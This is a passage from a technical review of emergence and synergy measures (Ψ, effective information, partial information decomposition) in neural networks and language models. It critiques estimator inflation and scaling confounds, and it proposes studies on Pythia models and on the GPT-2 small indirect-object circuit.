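The comparison includes only eight models, which come from several families with different training data, so size isn't the only thing that varies. According to the 2024 preprint, "only limited experiments" link IE to sudden improvements with size. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) omit that remark from the conference version, which has the same title.

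### Estimates above the possible maximum

A simpler experiment shows what is probably behind the rise. Chen and colleagues gave four models every possible list of four different countries chosen from 25, which makes 303,600 lists. A model's state can't contain more information about its input than the input has, so the maximum is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits after one country and log₂ 303,600 = 18.21 bits after four. They reported these values, in bits:

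| Model | 1 country | 2 countries | 3 countries | 4 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (0.8 billion parameters) | 4.64 | 9.44 | 15.09 | 27.59 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | 4.69 | 9.46 | 15.32 | 28.44 |
| Gemma (2.5 billion) | 4.64 | 9.44 | 15.27 | 44.08 |
| OpenLlama (3 billion) | 4.69 | 9.47 | 15.29 | 52.28 |
| Maximum possible | 4.64 | 9.23 | 13.75 | 18.21 |

(These appear to be the sequence term alone, because IE after a single token is 0 by definition.)

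The models' estimates agree closely until the fourth country, where all of them are far above the maximum. Different lists almost always produce different states, as with the 12 bits in the information bottleneck dispute, so every layer after the first passes on the full 18.21 bits. This would also be true of an untrained model. The exact IE on these lists is therefore 18.21 − 4.64 = 13.57 bits for all four models, regardless of size.

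The error comes from the estimator, a separate neural network that learns to give high scores to matched pairs of states (from the same list) and low scores to mismatched pairs. The estimate grows with the gap between these scores. After one country, about one mismatched pair in 25 looks exactly like a matched pair, which keeps the gap finite. After four countries, every list is unique and no mismatched pair looks like a matched one, so the estimator can widen the gap for as long as it trains. In the published algorithm, it trains for up to 10,000 passes on a single shuffle of the data, and the researchers keep the highest estimate.

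A larger model can make this worse. Its states are longer lists of numbers, and Chen and colleagues enlarge the estimator to match. The estimator's first layer has about six times as many weights for OpenLlama as for GPT-2 large, which makes the pairs easier to memorise. The same error probably affects the arithmetic results. Those prompts differ only in six numbers below 100, which carry at most 40 bits, but the scale on the graph of IE runs to 250.

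It is also not entirely clear which models the researchers measured. The paper lists GPT-2 XL as having 12 layers, and its detailed results fit that number, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and the smallest GPT-2 has 12. The researchers may have misdescribed the model, or they may have run the smallest GPT-2 and labeled it GPT-2 XL.

Even within one model, IE doesn't consistently rise with ability. GPT-2 XL's IE rose from 26.8 bits after four list items to 82.5 bits after six, while its accuracy at adding a new country to the list fell from 88% to 22%. On the harder task of continuing lists of Asian countries, its accuracy rose from 15% after four items to 85% after six.

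Chen and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate much larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose activations they couldn't access. They computed IE as GPT-2 XL or Gemma processed text from these models. By the ninth token, IE in GPT-2 XL was 39.2 bits for GPT-4's text, 45.3 for Claude 3 Opus's and 19.4 for human text. This method measures how a small model processes different texts, so it doesn't measure the internal workings of the models that wrote them. The largest model whose activations they measured is GPT-NeoX.

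### Scores that apply to one model at a time

The layer profiles of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cover several model families, but they can't show whether one model has more synergy than another. They use a synergy-redundancy rank, which depends only on the order of the heads within a model. Multiplying every head's synergy by ten would leave the ranks unchanged.

Rescaling then removes the size of the differences between layers. Suppose the average rank difference runs from −5 to 5 across the layers of one model and from −300 to 300 across those of another. After rescaling, both profiles run from 0 to 1. They can show that the peak is in a different place in a larger model, but not that it is higher. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention one trend with model size, citing other research which found that middle layers contain the most multilingual features and that this pattern strengthens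 in larger models. That finding is based on counting features, not measuring synergy.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) keeps the values in bits but warns against comparing them across models. It applies PID to the probabilities that a language model gives to text, with two premises from an essay as the sources and a claim as the target. The researchers tested three models, the largest of which was Mistral-7B, on 325 of these triples. Average synergy was positive in all three models. Redundancy was 5 to 38 times as high for premises from the same essay as for shuffled ones, and the ratio was higher in the larger models. The paper advises against reading much into this trend, because the models may differ in the probabilities they give to text in general. Because the sources are pieces of text, the paper doesn't measure synergy between a model's parts.

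*Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) represents a model as a network of interacting neurons and uses "degree of emergence" for a score of how varied and how regular the network's structure is. A rise in that score wouldn't imply a rise in synergy.

### How width alone moves a score

Suppose a macro-variable has 1 bit of information about its own future, and each unit has 0.02 bits about that future. Ψ is then 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 bits with 10 units and 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1 bit with 100. Dividing by the macro-variable's entropy doesn't remove this dependence on the number of units, because the entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

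| Units | Ψ (bits) | Bias in Ψ with 1,000 samples (bits) | Pairs of units | Groups of two or more units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.007 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.04 | 1,225 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | −1 | −0.07 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | −19 | −0.72 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

The third column gives the error from chance patterns, assuming on-off units. To keep it the same, a larger model needs proportionally more samples.

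Ψ doesn't always fall as width increases. In one example, on-off units change at random, except that the majority value among them persists. Each unit carries less information about the majority as the number of units grows, and Ψ is 0.51 bits with 11 units and 0.54 with 101. Whether Ψ falls with size therefore depends on how quickly the information per unit shrinks, which has to be measured.

The first redundancy correction from Sas and colleagues removes the width effect in the 0.02-bit example. Under MMI, it adds back 0.02 bits for every unit but one, so Ψ becomes 0.98 bits at any width. But adding one silent neuron to the 100 units makes the correction 0 and leaves Ψ at −1 bit. Larger models have more neurons, so they are more likely to include a silent one.

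Corrections can also change which system scores higher. In the simulated flocks, Ψ for the birds that didn't avoid each other rose from −1.39 to 0.66 after the first correction, still below the moderately avoiding flock's 0.78. After the full correction, the flock that didn't avoid each other scored higher. Both flocks had ten birds, so differences in redundancy can change a ranking even when the number of units is the same.

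Averages and maximums over pairs both depend on the number of units. If a model with 48 heads has 1 bit of synergy in a single pair and none elsewhere, the average over all pairs is 0.0009 bits. In a model with 1,440 heads, the same bit gives an average of 0.000001 bits. Maximums tend to rise with the number of units, even when the units are unrelated. With 1,000 samples of unrelated on-off units, the highest apparent mutual information between any two is typically about 0.011 bits among 144 units and 0.017 bits among 1,440.

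### A study that could answer the question

A fair comparison needs one family of models that differ in little except size. Pythia is a good candidate, because its developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints throughout. It also has an uneven layout that helps separate size from the number of heads:

| Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
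|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same layout, as do the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The number of heads therefore can't explain a difference within either pair. If a score drops at 1 billion parameters and recovers at 1.4 billion, the number of heads is probably the cause.

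The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Give every model the same text to read.
2. Draw the same number of heads from each model, say 48, spread evenly over relative depth, and repeat the draw many times. In the largest model, 48 heads are only 3% of the total, so the draws will miss most pairs of heads that work together. The same-layout pairs are a check on this.
3. Sort each unit's activity into the same number of equally common levels, and use the same number of samples and the same estimator at every size.
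4. Divide synergy by the target's entropy. If synergy is 0.2 bits out of 2 in a small model and 0.3 out of 6 in a large one, it has risen in bits but fallen from 10% to 5% of the target. This works only after sorting into levels, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units of measurement.
5. Build a separate block-shuffled null for each size, because heads in larger models may have longer memories. The untrained version of each model is a second baseline.
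6. Write down the predicted direction and shape of the trend, and the benchmark, before reading the benchmark scores.

Random projections are an alternative to sampling attention heads. Each projection is a randomly weighted sum of all the units, so a researcher can get the same number of variables from a model of any width. Rajpal and Goodman used 24 projections of their 500 reservoir units to test whether networks with different settings learn the same representation. Their score was the information that the representation kept about the settings, divided by the information in the projections. They fitted and scored their estimator on separate sequences and reported a null with shuffled labels. Changing the number of projections changed their score but not its trend, so a scaling study should fix this number in advance.

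A correlation between synergy and benchmark scores across the eight final models would be weak evidence that the two are connected. Benchmark scores generally rise with size, so anything else that rises with size, such as the width of the residual stream, will correlate with them. To separate size from ability, a researcher can compare a late checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter model with an earlier checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model that has the same benchmark score. If the larger model still has a higher share of synergy, ability can't explain the difference. If synergy follows the benchmark score across checkpoints of both models, size affects synergy only through ability.

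A researcher also has to define a jump beforehand. Krakauer and colleagues look for a break in scaling, where a single rule no longer describes both small and large systems. If synergy grows as a fixed power of size, plotting it against size on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, and a break is a change in the slope. In some image networks, test error rises and then falls as the network grows, but they don't count this as emergence because ordinary linear regression can show it too. They are more persuaded by unpublished work that found a change in the statistical structure of the network's weights at the peak of the error. By the same standard, a jump in synergy would be convincing only if the researcher could also identify a new coarse-grained variable that appears in the larger models and predicts what they do.

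## Checking the result against known features and circuits

A synergy score or a gain in EI is more useful if it corresponds to something identifiable by other means. A researcher can check this by building a system with a known macro-variable and seeing whether the method finds it, or by applying the method to a real network whose parts are already partly understood. Researchers have done some of this work on artificial systems but very little on language models.

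### Training a network to maximise Ψ

*Learning Causally Emergent Representations* (Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, 2023) showed on synthetic data that a neural network can learn a macro-variable instead of being given one. *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further. One network converts the system's state into a candidate *V*. Other networks, called critics, estimate the terms of Ψ. One critic estimates how well *V* predicts its own future, and a separate critic for each unit estimates how well that unit predicts *V*'s future. The first network then adjusts *V* to raise the estimated Ψ.

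McSharry and colleagues' main test used random strings of bits with two regularities. The parity of all the bits except the last had a 99% chance of persisting at each step, and so did the last bit, the "extra bit". The parity has a Ψ of 0.92 bits, while the extra bit has a Ψ of 0 because it is itself a unit. The method learned the parity and estimated its Ψ correctly. When they removed the units' terms from the objective and rewarded only self-prediction, it learned the extra bit instead.

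They then trained a second network with a penalty for sharing information with the first network's variable. It learned the XOR of the parity and the extra bit, which they had not planned. This "bonus bit" persists 98% of the time and has a Ψ of 0.86 bits, so it counts as emergent. But someone who already tracks the parity and the extra bit learns nothing new from it. A search can therefore find more emergent variables than there are separate regularities in the system.

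The result was less clear in the Game of Life. The system contained a glider, a pattern that moves diagonally while cycling through four shapes. A classifier given the learned variable could identify the current shape 53% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing and 35% when given a variable trained only on self-prediction. The classifier could not recover the glider's position from the learned variable at all, although a person watching the grid would probably mention position first.

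McSharry and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network on the bit strings. Its hidden state contained the extra bit but almost no information about the parity, which they take as a sign that standard methods miss emergent features. A simpler explanation is that storing the parity would not have lowered the training loss. They used squared error, which scores each bit separately, and knowing the parity doesn't help to predict any single bit. We should expect to find an emergent variable inside a trained network only if storing it lowers the training loss.

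For brain recordings, nobody knows the right answer, and the only check was whether Ψ was positive after an MMI-based correction for redundancy. It was positive for electrodes on a macaque's brain and for two kinds of human recording. These values may be too high, because Ψ is inflated if the critics underestimate what the units predict, and the first network can learn to exploit the critics' mistakes. McSharry and colleagues recognise this risk and retrain the critics after freezing *V*. With 64 electrodes, an underestimate of only 0.0125 per electrode would account for the entire Ψ of 0.8 reported from training on the macaque data. In the human magnetic recordings, Ψ was 3.0 during training, and the corrected value after retraining was 2.6. The correction can only raise Ψ, so the drop suggests that the training value was inflated, although the reported spreads overlap.

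### Maximising EI under a constraint

Yang and colleagues, who reduced brain scans to a single number in their 2023 study, search for macro-variables with high EI. They extend the Neural Information Squeezer, which encodes the fine state *x*, predicts the next macro-state with a function *f* and decodes it:

$$\max\; EI(f) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \text{decode}(f(\text{encode}(x_t))) - x_{t+1} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

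The constraint rules out macro-variables that have high EI but carry little information about the real system. Yang and colleagues introduced it partly in response to Eberhardt and Lee's objections. They give more weight to macro-states that are rare in the data, to imitate an intervention that sets every macro-state equally often. They then compare EI per dimension with that of a model that keeps all the original dimensions.

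In one test, Yang and colleagues used a standard epidemic model whose known macro-variables are the susceptible and infected shares of the population. They gave the system only four numbers, two noisy copies of each share. The learned dynamics matched the true ones after a change of coordinates, which was needed because the system returned functions of the two shares instead of the shares themselves. A researcher who did not already know the macro-variables might not have recognised them in these functions.

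Another test used 16 simulated birds in two groups that turned at different rates. The system learned eight macro-variables, four of which depended mainly on positions in one group and four on positions in the other. Ψ was strongly negative for these birds, which left open whether there was emergence.

In the brain scans, emergence was highest with one macro-variable, although 27 gave better predictions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted. Averaging EI over dimensions could also favour the smaller model. For example, if one variable has an EI of 3 bits and 26 others have 2 bits each, all 27 total 55 bits but average only 2.04, which is less than the 3 bits of the first variable alone.

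The single variable depended most on visual areas, which Yang and colleagues suggest might be the brain's "synergistic core" while people watch a film. They add that confirming this would require an information decomposition. Luppi and colleagues give a reason for doubt, because they found that redundancy dominates in the brain's sensory regions. The two families of measures may identify different parts of the brain.

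### Circuits and features in language models

None of these searches involved a language model, where interpretability researchers have identified many parts by other methods. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small is given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" and predicts "Anna". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that one name occurs twice, and others steer later heads away from that name. "Name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output, and backup heads take over if someone disables the name movers.

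An induction head is a simpler and more general part that helps the model predict token B after token A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. Sparse-autoencoder features are another standard of comparison.

Apparently nobody has yet published a head-by-head comparison between synergy scores and a known circuit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues relate their synergistic core to earlier findings only by layer, which is a weak test because heads in the same layer can do very different jobs. Half of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 small circuit are in the last three of the model's twelve layers, where the researchers' maps of other models would lead us to expect redundancy. Redundancy would make sense for the backup heads, but it's less obvious for the rest.

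A measure that covers only one token ahead could also miss an induction circuit. The earlier head copies information about A to B's position when the model first reads B. The induction head uses that information when A appears again, which may be hundreds of tokens later.

Riedl and Rosas describe a study that comes close to linking synergy to specific attention heads. It examined how language models track what different agents believe. By their account, the models normally represent each agent's beliefs separately, and use dedicated "integration heads" only when one agent's beliefs depend on another's. Riedl and Rosas call these heads synergistic but don't cite a measurement of their synergy, so measuring it would be a good place to start.

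### Indirect evidence

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, studied how heads in the same layer work together, using game theory instead of information theory. They disable a head by making it attend almost equally to all tokens, and measure performance as the log-odds of the correct answer. For two heads, the Harsanyi dividend is the gain from having both minus the gains from having each one alone:

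| How two heads contribute | Head 1 alone | Head 2 alone | Both | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination helps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds its own contribution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For a larger group, the dividend is what remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Qu and colleagues treated heads that share keys and values as one player. This left eight players per layer and 256 combinations, few enough to test them all. In models from the Llama and Qwen families, a few combinations had large positive dividends, most were close to zero and some were negative.

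If cooperation is this sparse, averaging a head's synergy over all its partners, as the synergy maps do, could hide the few combinations that matter. Qu and colleagues interpret negative dividends as competition between heads. But two heads that duplicate each other also have a negative dividend, as the last row of the table shows, so backup heads could produce this result without competing.

Pigozzi and Levin compared emergence in their reinforcement-learning agents with five standard statistics, including entropy and autocorrelation. For any statistic and task, at most 6% of runs showed a significant correlation, which is about what a 5% significance threshold produces by chance. They conclude that emergence captures something new. The result is evidence that their score doesn't just measure autocorrelation. But a random number would also be uncorrelated with the standard statistics, so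 the lack of correlation doesn't show that the score matches a meaningful feature.

A check against existing labels is more convincing. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) provide one in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. They apply PID to the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The sources are the current step and the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. All three are text converted into numbers and sorted into categories. They score a step as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps exceeds both its unique information and its synergy.

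They tested the score on PRMBench, a benchmark that includes reasoning with annotated redundant steps. The score identified these steps over 10 percentage points more accurately than measures of text similarity or information gain. The number of repetitive steps also correlated strongly with the length of the reasoning, but longer reasoning has more steps to count. The benchmark result shows that PID can recover a category defined without it, but that category is redundancy in text, so the result is little evidence about synergy between heads.

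### Joint statistics from pairwise rules

Even a perfect synergy measure might not single out the parts of a circuit. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mechanisms from behaviours. A high-order mechanism is a rule that involves three or more elements at once. High-order behaviour is a statistical pattern that appears only when we consider several elements together. Synergy measures high-order behaviour, which can occur without a high-order mechanism.

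Their example is a group of three units in which each pair tends to take opposite values. Three on-off units can't all differ, so at least two must match. In the extreme case, the system never enters the two states in which all three match and spends equal time in the other six. The total correlation is then 3 − log₂ 6 = 0.415 bits. Each pair shares only 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits for all three pairs. The remaining 0.170 bits are the amount by which synergy exceeds redundancy when any two units are sources and the third is the target, even though every rule in the system concerns just two units.

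Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, adds that whether a mechanism counts as high-order depends on which variables the description includes. Leaving out a variable that affects several others can create a joint dependence among those that remain. This is a serious concern for neural networks because researchers rarely record every unit.

A high-order mechanism can also be invisible. Pérez-Reche gives the example of three units that take the values −1 and +1 and always sum to 1. Exactly one is then −1, so the product of all three is always −1. If a neuron computed that product, its output would never change, and a researcher would find no information in it. Natural inputs could hide a mechanism in a trained network in the same way.

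More synergy also does not necessarily mean a stronger group mechanism. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that synergy depends in a complex, nonlinear way on the balance between pairwise and group interactions.

Interpretability methods can also disagree with synergy measures because many of them look for a single direction that carries a property. Once that direction counts as a unit, the property has no synergy.

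### Swapping the value of a named variable

Causal abstraction is a stricter check because it tests whether the network uses a variable in the way the researcher claims. She writes a simple model of the task with named variables and says which part of the network's activity holds each one. She then replaces the activity in one of those parts with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

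Suppose a network has to compute A XOR B. In one layer, neuron 1 copies A, neuron 2 copies B, and neuron 3 already holds A XOR B. The later layers read only neuron 3.

| Part of the layer | Information about the answer | Synergy | Effect of swapping in values from an input with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | The output never changes |
| Neuron 3 | 1 bit | None, as it is one unit | The output always changes |

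Neurons 1 and 2 have the maximum synergy, but the later layers don't use it. The researcher should count only swaps that are expected to change the output. With random inputs, half of the swaps are expected to leave it unchanged, so counting all swaps would make neurons 1 and 2 appear to pass 50% of the time.

The test can only evaluate a variable that somebody has thought of, and swapping values can create off-manifold activations, as Grant and colleagues showed. If a second trained network locates the variable, that network may do some of the computation attributed to the first. Riedl and Rosas regard causal abstraction and PID as complementary, which seems right because PID can help researchers choose where to look for a variable, and swapping can then test it.

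### A test on the GPT-2 small circuit

The circuit for choosing the right name is a good place to combine them. The prompts need some care, because they determine how much synergy the task contains. The answer depends on which two names appear and which one is repeated:

| Size of the pool of names | The two names alone (bits) | The repeated name alone (bits) | Both (bits) | Synergy minus redundancy (bits) |
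|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.64 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

If every prompt uses Anna and Tom, the repeated name alone gives away the answer. With a pool of 100 names, the model has to combine the two pieces of information. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Record each head's full output at the position in the sentence where it does its work, and sort the outputs into a few clusters.
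2. Measure how far synergy about the correct name exceeds redundancy for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads, and rank the heads on half of the prompts.
3. Count how many of the 36 highest-ranked heads belong to the circuit, using the other half to check the ranking. Chance alone would give 6.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.
4. Shuffle the ranks within each layer and count again, to see whether depth explains the overlap.
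5. Repeat the count with simpler rankings, such as each head's individual information about the answer.
6. Swap the outputs of the most synergistic pairs between prompts, and compare the effect with swaps of other pairs from the same layers.

A small overlap would not by itself count against the synergy measure. A name mover whose output contains the whole answer leaves nothing for another head to add, so it would have no synergy with any other head even though it is essential to the circuit. Testing particular pairs would be more informative. A head that carries the two candidate names should have synergy with one that signals which name is repeated, and swapping the second head's signal should make the model choose the other name.
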